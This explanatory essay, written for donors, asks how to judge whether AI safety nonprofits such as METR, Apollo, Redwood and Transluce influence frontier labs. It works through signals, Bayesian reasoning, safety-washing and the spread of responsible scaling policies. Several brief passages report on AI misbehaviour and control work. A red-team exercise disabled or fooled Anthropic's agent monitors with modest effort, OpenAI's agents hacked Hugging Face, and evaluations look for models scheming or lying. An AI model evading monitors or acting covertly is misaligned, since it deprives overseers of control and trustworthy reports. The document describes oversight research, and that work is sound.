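# What a frontier lab's adoption, access and contracts show about an AI safety organisation's influence

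## What donors are trying to learn from a lab's dealings with a nonprofit

AI safety nonprofits study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how its developers might prevent it. Much of their work concerns frontier labs, the few companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, that develop the most capable general AI models. A nonprofit has no authority over a lab, but the lab may adopt a method the nonprofit proposed, cite its research, let its staff test an unreleased model, pay it for a service or hire its people. Nonprofits often present such dealings to donors as evidence that their work matters, and donors have to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

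Large sums depend on judgements of this kind. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

### Why donors fall back on proxies

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, can recommend a malaria programme because researchers have run trials that compare deaths with and without it. Nobody can run such a trial on work to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. The catastrophe has not happened, and if it never does, a donor still cannot tell whether a particular nonprofit prevented it or whether it would not have happened anyway.

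In September 2025, Austin Chen of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, offered some guesses about why AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell. In the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, he pointed to long feedback loops and to how much the value of any piece of work depends on background assumptions. For instance, a donor who expects labs to drop their safety policies under commercial pressure will see little value in an organisation that improves those policies, however well it does so. *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* lists some attempts to fill the gap, by funders such as Longview, which published only their criteria, and by individual writers such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the organisations one by one.

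One participant in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects*, a thread about projects that aim at the far future, thought that nobody can do better than judge people's track records and the quality of their reasoning. The thread also contains the opposite view, that even a rough numerical estimate is worth having because good reasoning in global health can be a very poor guide to actual impact. Both approaches need a record of results. For an organisation that hopes to change how labs behave, its dealings with labs make up much of that record.

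Donors cannot directly observe how much a nonprofit reduces risk, so they use its dealings with a lab as a proxy. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* does this openly. It covers 18 public AI safety funding proposals that were open on 31 July 2026, with an outcome to forecast for each. For Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, the outcome is that a frontier lab or a government AI safety institute documents its use of those tools in an official model evaluation. Passing citations and attention on social media do not count. This is a fairly demanding proxy, and it suits some kinds of work better than others. The forecasters left out proposals that did not fit their chosen outcome, and they say the method captures awareness-raising poorly.

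The same exercise compares donating nothing to each organisation, part of its funding goal, or all of it. It includes a forecast for donating nothing because other donors may step in. That forecast estimates what the organisation would achieve without this donor's money. A claim about a lab depends on a different counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the organisation had not acted. A donor can be right about one and wrong about the other, since a gift may well keep a nonprofit running even if the lab it advises would have done the same things without the advice.

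Small donors also have less information than large ones. A Coefficient Giving recruiting appeal in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists special access to private information about grantees and their impact as one of the job's attractions. Everyone else has only the published documents and whatever the nonprofit chooses to send. Much of this money comes from the effective altruism movement. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, by a writer who works with the charity ProVeg International, complains that most donors in the movement estimate a grant's impact before paying it and never find out whether the estimate was right.

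### The causal chain

For a nonprofit to lower risk by way of a lab, five things have to happen in order.

1. The organisation produces work: a finding, a method, a test, a proposal.
2. The lab notices it. Somebody with a say in the matter reads it or hears about it.
3. The lab changes a document or a practice. The document may be its frontier safety policy, the published protocol by which a lab tests its models for severe risks and ties safeguards to the results. A practice is a standing procedure, such as running a certain test on every new model.
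4. The lab's conduct changes. It delays a release, restricts a feature or repairs a safeguard in a case where it would otherwise have carried on.
5. Risk falls.

An organisation has influenced a lab if the lab makes a change it would not have made, or not as soon, without the organisation's work. The chain must therefore hold as far as the lab's conduct, or at least its documents and practices. Even if all five things happen, the organisation may have had no influence, because the lab may have been about to do the same on its own.

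Some arithmetic helps to show why early evidence is worth less than it seems. If the work exists, the probability that it lowers risk through the lab is

P(notice) × P(change, given notice) × P(conduct, given change) × P(lower risk, given conduct).

Suppose a donor who knows nothing else gives each of the four factors a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/16, or about 6%. Proof that the lab read the work raises the product to 1/8, and proof that the lab also rewrote a document because of the work raises it to 1/4. These probabilities are invented, and a real donor would have reasons to change them, but evidence about an early step would still leave the later factors unchanged.

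The last factor is the hardest to estimate, even when the earlier ones go well. Pre-deployment evaluations, in which outsiders test a model before its public release, are a good example. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how evaluators usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. If the model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests. If it lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. An evaluation can clearly change what a lab does, but the lab may be responding sensibly to a test that missed the danger. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean much outside the test settings.

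Five signals recur in nonprofits' accounts of their work with labs, and they bear on different parts of the chain.

| Signal | Where it bears on the chain | What a donor still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The lab noticed the work | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Adoption | The lab changed a document or practice | Whether it would have done so anyway, and whether it keeps to the change |
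| Access | The organisation can produce better work, with an audience at the lab | What the lab did with the findings |
| Payment | The lab noticed the organisation and wants something from it | What the lab is buying, and whether the money affects the organisation's judgement |
| Staff moves | Someone from the lab improves the organisation's work, or someone from the organisation carries its ideas into the lab | What that person does in the new post |

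Citations often appear in a system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. METR, for example, has pointed readers to labs' system cards for further discussion of its evaluations. Access is easier to misread than a citation, because it is an input to an organisation's work but can easily be listed as a result. Granting access shows that a lab is willing to let outsiders look, but doesn't show whether it will change anything in response to their findings.

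### Four organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, it took its new name and became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from frontier lab employees, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models.

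Apollo Research began in 2023 and looks for what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues objectives its developers did not intend. According to its *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025. It has been a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) since 2026, and it offers a tool for monitoring AI agents.

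Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley. Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. It specialises in AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to deceive the people who run it. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* states that it advises labs including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In August 2026, it published a joint investigation with METR into how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

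Transluce, the youngest of the four, launched in October 2024 and builds open-source tools for analysing AI systems, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, SCAI's profile of its co-founder and chief executive. It is also a 501(c)(3), and its *Governance* page adds that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses how much it receives from people at labs. In 2025, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. All of these donations were unrestricted, and the labs themselves gave nothing.

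ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with three of these organisations (Apollo, METR and Transluce) and a fourth evaluator, Goodfire, for assessments inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, of 13 November 2026, describes a six-week stay. Donors can expect to read about these agreements in the next round of fundraising appeals.

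### What nonprofits tell their donors

METR writes progress reports for its supporters every few months. Several of the signals appear within four pages of its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November. METR had reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and it quoted Anthropic beside that item. It had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and continued helping companies develop their frontier safety policies. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had joined METR from OpenAI. On the first page, METR told donors that each of its three main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

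METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June gives far more space to access. It opens with the Frontier Risk Report, for which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies use them. METR called this access unprecedented. The progress report also describes how a METR researcher worked from inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

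Nearly all of this counts as work produced in the causal chain, though the lab is certain to read it. The exercise at Anthropic looks like a strong candidate for influence, since engineers can act on a list of holes in a monitoring system. But METR told its donors what the exercise found without saying what Anthropic did about it, which a donor would need to know to judge influence.

METR's appeal to donors seems to rely more on its research than on its contacts with labs. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February is almost entirely about research: experiments on how well one model can monitor another, new data on how much AI speeds up programmers, and longer tasks for measuring AI agents. METR's *Why donate?* page gives three results as reasons to donate, and mentions the labs' participation in only one of them, the Frontier Risk Report. METR also aims to inform governments and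 the public, who can use its measurements whatever the labs do with them. Influencing labs is one of several ways such an organisation can reduce risk, so donors could still have good reason to fund it even if the evidence of that influence were weak.

The organisations make claims of adoption mostly in their standing descriptions of themselves. METR writes that it prototyped an approach for tying safeguards to measured capabilities and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. On its *Careers* page, it claims a little less, saying that it "helped propose" such policies. Transluce told prospective donors on Manifund that developers had used its systems to align frontier models like Anthropic's Claude 4. Redwood Research says that AI companies and other researchers have built on its control research, and on its blog it names two of the papers it has in mind, which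 a sceptical reader could start by checking. These statements may all be true, but none includes an estimate of what the labs would have done otherwise.

### What money follows

On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The previous autumn it had given a figure of about $15 million for its three workstreams in 2026. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because commitments can run over several years and METR had taken on new projects, but the growth is clear. It coincided with the Frontier Risk Report and METR's access to four labs, but the timing cannot establish that access brought in the money. Funding for the whole field was rising in the same months, and Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio in August alone. METR's published research was also drawing attention, including a profile in the *New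 York Times*.

Apollo's first large grant came before it had any lab partnership to show. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 to help start the organisation, which planned to study how to evaluate whether AI models are aligned and safe, and in particular whether they are deceptive (*Apollo Research*, 2023). The earliest lab partnership in Apollo's own chronology is its 2024 test of o1, so Open Philanthropy was backing a plan and the people behind it. By the time it recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support, it could describe Apollo as an organisation that develops evaluations.

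A change in Redwood's standing with labs would not explain the swing in its income. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which draws on Redwood's tax filing, puts the organisation's revenue at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working in 2024 and spent $2.9 million that year. The filing does not name the donors who stopped giving. They may not have lost confidence in Redwood, because a charity that depends on a few large grants can record several years' support in one year and almost nothing in the next.

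## Stating a claim of influence so that it can be tested

METR says of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, "Many AI developers have since adopted policies built on this idea." It is hard to think of evidence that would disprove this, because "many" could mean four developers or forty, and a policy can build on an idea that its drafters got from someone other than METR. METR does not say that it caused the adoption, though a donor could easily read the sentence that way.

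Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, works through a very similar case, in which one organisation claims to have influenced another's strategy. Her example of an untestable statement is that a programme "had benefits", because even a disastrous programme will probably have benefited someone. She would replace "X influenced Y" with a statement that names X's piece of work, the document Y produced with its help, and the section of Y's strategy that came out of it. This statement is narrower, but evidence can count for or against it.

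### Rewriting METR's claim

A donor can reach such a statement about a lab by asking seven questions. METR's sentence concerns the type of policy that METR called a responsible scaling policy (RSP). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when the organisation was still ARC Evals, describes an RSP as setting out what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

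| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which lab? | Anthropic |
| Which decision? | What to put in its first RSP |
| What changed? | Anthropic promised to pause if its models' dangerous capabilities outran its protections |
| When? | By September 2023 |
| Through whom? | Named staff at ARC Evals, talking to the named people who drafted the policy |
| Compared with what? | Anthropic would have left the promise out, or made it at least a year later |
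| What would one expect to see if the claim were false? | Drafts that contain the promise and predate the conversations, or drafters who credit someone else |

The rewritten claim is that ARC Evals staff persuaded Anthropic's drafters to include a promise to pause, which Anthropic would otherwise have omitted or made at least a year later. METR has not made this claim, and it may well be false, but a donor could check whether it is true.

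A claim of influence is easier to test one lab at a time because the rival explanations differ between labs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that sixteen companies committed at the AI Seoul Summit to testing their models for severe risks. Only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed policies. For the other thirteen, an obvious alternative to METR's influence is that governments had asked them for a policy.

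METR put its RSP proposal online on 26 September 2023, and the page already refers readers to an Anthropic blog post about responsible scaling, so Anthropic can't have got the idea from that page. If ARC Evals influenced Anthropic, it probably did so in private; the page mentions consultations with "several parties". It also credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. A donor would have to ask which of these people spoke to Anthropic, and in what capacity.

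Some evaluators would drop the question "compared with what?" Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) argue in *Clearing the fog* that estimates of net effect cannot capture the complexity of a policy change, and that evaluators should instead establish whether a clearly defined process took place. In their example, a conservation network in Uganda believed it had persuaded the wildlife authority to give local communities more of the fee that tourists pay to see gorillas. There was no similar case without the network to compare this one with.

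The evaluators therefore traced how the authority had reached its decision, as Befani explains in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017). Communities were pressing for a larger share because the fee had just gone up. One member of the network also belonged to the authority. The network's research had linked illegal activity in the park to discontent about the money, which worried officials. Befani concluded that the network hadn't produced the change by itself. The evaluators' confidence in parts of the claim stayed low because they couldn't reach some people who might have had stronger evidence.

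Donors asking about labs will often be in the same position, and tracing the process is probably the best they can do. But they still need to compare what the lab did with what it would have done without the nonprofit, since a nonprofit can attend every meeting that leads to a policy the lab would have adopted anyway.

The last question in the table is the easiest to skip. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group advises evaluators to ask what observable traces each step of a supposed process might have left. A donor should ask the same about the rival explanation, preferably before looking at any evidence. Befani warns that evaluators tend to look for evidence that would confirm the claim and neglect evidence that would refute it.

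### How far a signal should move a donor

Labs sometimes cite, pay or invite in organisations that have no effect on them. To judge a signal, a donor needs to know how much more probable it is if the organisation had influence than if it had none. This number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, given influence) / P(signal, given no influence)

Bayes' rule gives the way to use it. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

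odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a donor is 30% confident that a nonprofit influenced a lab. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The lab then cites the nonprofit's work in public. The donor thinks a lab would do this 80% of the time if the nonprofit had influenced it, and 50% of the time if not, because labs cite plenty of work that changes nothing. Multiplying the odds by 80/50, or 1.6, raises them to about 0.69, which is a probability of 41%.

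Suppose instead that the lab makes a costly change that only this nonprofit had proposed. Such changes are rare even with influence, so the donor puts the probability at 30% with influence and 3% without. The ratio is 10, the odds rise to about 4.3, and the donor should be 81% confident that the nonprofit had influence. A costly change is less likely than a citation whether or not the nonprofit has influence, but it is much stronger evidence when it happens.

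On the same figures, the donor's confidence in the claim of influence should drop from 30% to about 15% if the lab never cites the nonprofit, but only to about 24% if it never makes the concession. So a missing citation is somewhat stronger evidence against influence than a missing concession, even though a citation is only weak evidence for it.

These probabilities are invented. Befani gives her own estimates for an organisation that claims to have shaped another's strategy, and the last column applies her estimates to the same 30% starting point.

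| What the evaluator finds | Probability with influence | Probability without | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| The organisation shared confidential drafts | 70% | 15% | 67% |
| The documents share a large amount of identical text | 50% | 5% | 81% |

Broad agreement between a lab's policy and a nonprofit's proposal is weak evidence of influence, because many institutions may hold the same position. A donor comparing the two documents should look for copied wording rather than shared themes.

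The result depends heavily on the probability without influence, and Befani expects people who favour a claim to set it too low. They may forget, for instance, that another organisation had published something similar. If a second group had been pressing the lab for the same costly change, the donor's 3% might really be 15%. The ratio would then be 2, and confidence would be only 46%. Anyone unsure which figure is right can report a range of 46% to 81%.

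A donor can also easily count the same evidence several times. Five independent citations would raise the donor's confidence from 30% to 82%, slightly more than the costly change does. But a lab that finds a nonprofit's work useful for publicity will probably cite it repeatedly, whether or not the work has changed anything. Befani suggests treating connected observations like these as a single piece of evidence.

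### Safety-washing

A lab can use safety work or safety partners to look responsible without changing its conduct to match. This is usually called safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. *Beware safety-washing* explains the incentive: a company that wins consumers' approval by labelling its product safe, green or humane doesn't need to do the extra work of making it so.

A visible partnership with a safety nonprofit can improve a lab's reputation with customers and journalists, earn goodwill from regulators, and make safety-minded researchers more willing to work there. The lab gets these benefits whether or not it acts on what the nonprofit tells it. A lab with no intention of changing would therefore still have good reason to seek out such partners, which is why signals that take a lab little effort are so likely to appear even when the nonprofit has no influence.

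*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a strong case that this is what has happened with outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Labs decide which evaluators get access, when they get it, and what they must keep confidential. Evaluators list the labs as partners on their websites, and gain standing when more labs will work with them. Insiders told the author that they would lose access if they publicly opposed a lab. The labs get free testing and better publicity, and give up almost nothing. The author knew of no model that a lab had blocked, postponed or restricted because of an outside evaluation.

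The insiders are anonymous, and a lab might well fix a problem without announcing who found it. The author also advises ControlAI, a campaign group, and recommends it to donors as a better use of their money. But nobody has to be lying for the argument to hold. Even if evaluators had no effect, labs would have much the same reasons to work with them, and donors would see much the same list of partners.

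METR has itself corrected overstatements of this kind. In remarks reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, with no formal expectation that the findings would inform a release decision. METR also warns in *Published company policies*, its index of safety policies, that listing a document does not mean it endorses the contents.

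A policy that a lab adopts for selfish reasons can still bind it later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will be harmed if it backs down. One kind is a public commitment, which CSET calls tying hands. If a lab publishes a safety policy to get good press, journalists, regulators and its own employees can cite it if the lab breaks it.

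METR's 2023 proposal relied on something like this. It let a developer include an exception for when rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent it. But the developer would have to make the embarrassing admission to its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR also hoped that voluntary policies would give everyone practice for later regulation. Similarly, a commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that lawmakers can more easily require outside evaluation if working evaluators already exist.

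The reply seems right about the value of adoption. How much a commitment binds a lab depends on whether its wording is precise enough for outsiders to notice a breach, and on whether anyone penalises the lab for one. Labs' conduct has not always matched their promises. But the reply gives a donor no additional reason to believe that a particular nonprofit brought the adoption about.

### Ranking the signals by cost

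CSET distinguishes three other kinds of cost. A lab may spend money at the start that it never recovers, as when it builds testing facilities. It may take on future costs, as when it submits to continuing verification. Or it may spend money up front and earn it back over time, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

The table lists the usual signals roughly in order of how much they require of the lab, starting with the least. The last row is a change in conduct, for comparison.

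| Signal | What it costs the lab | What would make it cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A sentence, about a finding the lab has chosen | The finding reflects badly on the lab |
| Payment or free computing | Little, next to a frontier lab's budget | The recipient can publish unwelcome results |
| Staff moves | An employee, if one leaves for the nonprofit; if the lab is hiring, it gains one | The lab gives the new employee power to hold up a release |
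| Adoption of a policy | Embarrassment if it breaks a clear promise | Precise limits, and outsiders who check them |
| Access | Staff time and the risk of leaks or bad publicity | Deeper access, and no veto over the report |
| A delayed or restricted model | Revenue, and perhaps its lead over competitors | Competitors do not wait |

The order can change with the terms. For instance, a lab can restrict access so that it gives up little by granting it. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Google DeepMind let outside groups test Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro before deployment, but only versions that already had safety training, and it did not let the testers train the models further. A lab might give up less by granting access on those terms than by making a precise public promise.

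An expensive change suggests that a lab means what it is doing, but a donor also needs evidence that the nonprofit influenced it, because the lab may have thought of the change without any help. For example, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. This was expensive, but Anthropic may have done it without any nonprofit asking. In the worked example, the 3% was so low because labs seldom make expensive changes for show and because nobody except the nonprofit had proposed this one.

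### Citation: METR's time horizon

METR's best-known result is a good test of how much a citation shows about influence. To measure a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks, mostly in software and research, and works out how long each would take a skilled human. It then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR introduced the method in early 2025, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates using more tasks.

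Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* begins its evidence with this measure. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a human about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human 12 hours. The essay also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

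This shows that Anthropic noticed METR's work and found it useful. The figures are also good advertising, since every model in the series is Anthropic's own and each does far better than the last. The essay does use the trend to warn that people could lose control of AI systems, and it supports having the option to slow or pause development. But the same figures can impress a customer and alarm a regulator, so Anthropic would have had reason to quote them even if METR had never affected a decision there.

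One way to judge a citation is to imagine the document without it. Without the citation, Anthropic's essay would lose a striking paragraph but keep most of its argument. The essay also cites two other public benchmarks, SWE-bench and CORE-Bench, and then uses internal company data because, it argues, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Anthropic also adopted METR's numbers, but not all of METR's caveats. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors listed common misreadings. He wrote that a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work independently. The estimates are also very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

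Anthropic had already explained in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that METR's figure measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long the model runs. Yet in June it wrote that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. It also described the trend as one in tasks that models can "reliably complete", and gave the 50% success rate only in a footnote.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology enthusiasts using METR's chart to claim that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as a sign of approaching catastrophe. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR employee, Sydney Von Arx, who thinks people are reading too much into the chart. Because people with opposite attitudes to risk cite the chart, a lab's decision to cite it is poor evidence that the lab has come to share METR's concerns.

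Labs also choose which results to repeat. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were closer to real work. It argues that the benchmark would not have had the same impact if METR had publicised that finding instead. This can't be tested directly, but labs probably cite impressive numbers more often than disappointing ones.

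A footnote to Anthropic's June essay contains a more telling citation, because it counts against a number that flattered the company. In a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic warned that the true figure was probably somewhat lower, and cited METR's research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Suppose a donor is 30% confident that METR influenced Anthropic, and thinks a lab would print such a caution 40% of the time with METR's influence and 10% without it. The footnote should raise the donor's confidence to 63%. This supports only the small claim that METR's research made Anthropic more careful about a productivity estimate. To support a claim about safety, the citation would have to appear where the lab explains a decision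 about a model, such as why it added a safeguard or delayed a release.

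## Tracing an adopted idea: responsible scaling policies

The first frontier safety policy from a frontier lab was published in September 2023, the same month METR began describing such policies. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published one. A donor is unlikely to find a better-documented case of labs adopting a safety nonprofit's idea, because the labs' policies are public and dated, and some name the people who helped.

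An RSP links three measures that a lab could also adopt separately: a capability threshold (an ability too dangerous for the developer's current protections), an evaluation that tests for it, and a safeguard that must be ready before the developer goes further. METR, writing as ARC Evals, gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer that couldn't stop users from getting such help would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it couldn't stop thieves from taking the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it would have to hold off developing further models with that ability.

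Anthropic's first policy proposed an exact threshold for judging whether a model was close to replicating itself. The test was a set of computer tasks that would each take a competent human roughly two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2023). One of the five example tasks was to retrain an open-source model so that it insulted anyone who asked for its birthday. A model would pass a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and would cross the threshold by passing half of the tasks.

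### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and Anthropic promised stricter protections at each higher level. METR's general description of RSPs went online a week later and included a forecast that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

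The British government was meanwhile preparing an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In September its Technology Secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to answers from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The request covered nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". A longer government paper with the same title, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), describes this as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and preparing to pause if the mitigations are not in place.

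OpenAI (2023) announced in its update for the summit, dated 26 October, that it was working on a Preparedness Framework, and it published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December. Google DeepMind announced its equivalent on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company planned to discuss the framework at a summit in Seoul the following week.

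The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. When METR updated its comparison of the policies in December 2025, it counted those of the first three labs and nine newer ones, from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. On that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a policy.

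### What the labs kept and what they changed

ARC Evals thought a good RSP should have five parts, and the table compares the first two labs' policies with those parts. "Effective compute" measures how far a model has been scaled up, counting better training methods as well as more computing power.

| Part | ARC Evals, September 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
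| Limits | Observations showing that it is unsafe to continue | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Four kinds of risk, each on a scale from low to critical |
| Protections | Whatever is necessary to contain catastrophic risks | Security against most thieves before training such a model; expert attempts to misuse it before release | Tighter security from "high" upwards; no release unless safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" |
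| Evaluation | Procedures for catching early warning signs | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or methods improve greatly |
| Response | Readiness to pause until protections improve | A pause in training, with finances planned to allow one | No further development unless safeguards bring the risk down to "high" |
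| Accountability | Outsiders can verify and criticise; no rushed changes | The board approves changes; a designated officer reports to it every quarter | Independent audits of test results; the board can overrule management |

Both labs covered all five parts, though they departed from ARC Evals in some places. Covering the same parts is, on its own, only broad agreement, which Befani rated the weakest of her three kinds of evidence.

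ARC Evals' description contains nothing equivalent to Anthropic's series of safety levels. ARC Evals had also suggested that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely if a model could, for instance, automate AI research. Anthropic postponed decisions about such cases by promising to define each new level before it trained models at the level below.

The two escape clauses also differ. ARC Evals' exception for dangerous rivals required a developer to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved its narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments and to make its case in public as far as possible. But it did not require itself to admit that its own models had become dangerous. OpenAI's framework has no such clause.

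OpenAI added persuasion to the list of dangers and promised more frequent tests than Anthropic had. It also promised independent audits, which Anthropic mentioned only in its early sketch of level four. But OpenAI's safety advisory group could not block management's decisions.

Google DeepMind's first framework kept less of the RSP idea. Google DeepMind (2024) set thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post published the week the framework was released, questions whether it deserves to be called an RSP. The post criticises the framework for containing no commitments, hardly connecting safety practices to test results, and being vague about the safeguards it does mention. If this is right, Google DeepMind had adopted the thresholds and tests without the commitments that would have constrained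 the company.

The twelve policies in METR's comparison vary even more. METR checked each policy for nine elements, some of which closely match ARC Evals' five parts.

| Element | Policies that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
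| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Almost any corporate risk policy would have the three elements found in every policy here (oversight, safeguards and regular updates), and a company could easily promise them without having heard of METR. The elements that make an RSP distinctive are less common. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds by METR's count, and Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI have no conditions for halting development.

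Only seven companies have thresholds, evaluation timing, both kinds of safeguard, conditions for halting development and accountability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR writes that "many" developers adopted policies built on its idea, which could mean seven companies on a strict count or twelve on a generous one. METR also checks only whether an element is present, so a vague intention counts the same as a firm promise. Labs have since weakened some of their promises.

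### Whom the labs credit

Anthropic gives ARC Evals the most credit. In its policy, it describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic goes further and credits ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its own approach. It also says ARC Evals' expertise was particularly useful for the tests for autonomous abilities.

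These acknowledgements were easy for Anthropic to make, but they are more informative than an ordinary citation. Anthropic gave away credit for the main idea when it could have claimed it, and it named a specific part of the policy that ARC Evals had worked on. The policy also cites government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and its security measures draw on a forthcoming report from RAND, a research institute.

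OpenAI says much less about where its framework came from. The Preparedness Framework recognises other organisations for "contributing to action in this space" and links to ARC Evals' page on RSPs, but it doesn't name them as its source. OpenAI's October update names a different precursor, a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had already reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the board had some features often associated with RSPs, such as a focus on the most capable systems and a strong emphasis on adversarial testing. But the board ruled only on whether to deploy a model, so it can't explain why OpenAI later set limits on development as well. ARC Evals and Anthropic are more plausible sources for those limits.

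OpenAI also argued that the name "responsible scaling" would be misleading, because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale. This is a reasonable objection, although ARC Evals had said that it meant "scaling" broadly. A donor who searches for labs with an "RSP" would therefore miss OpenAI, while someone who counts every safety framework as an RSP would give METR too much credit.

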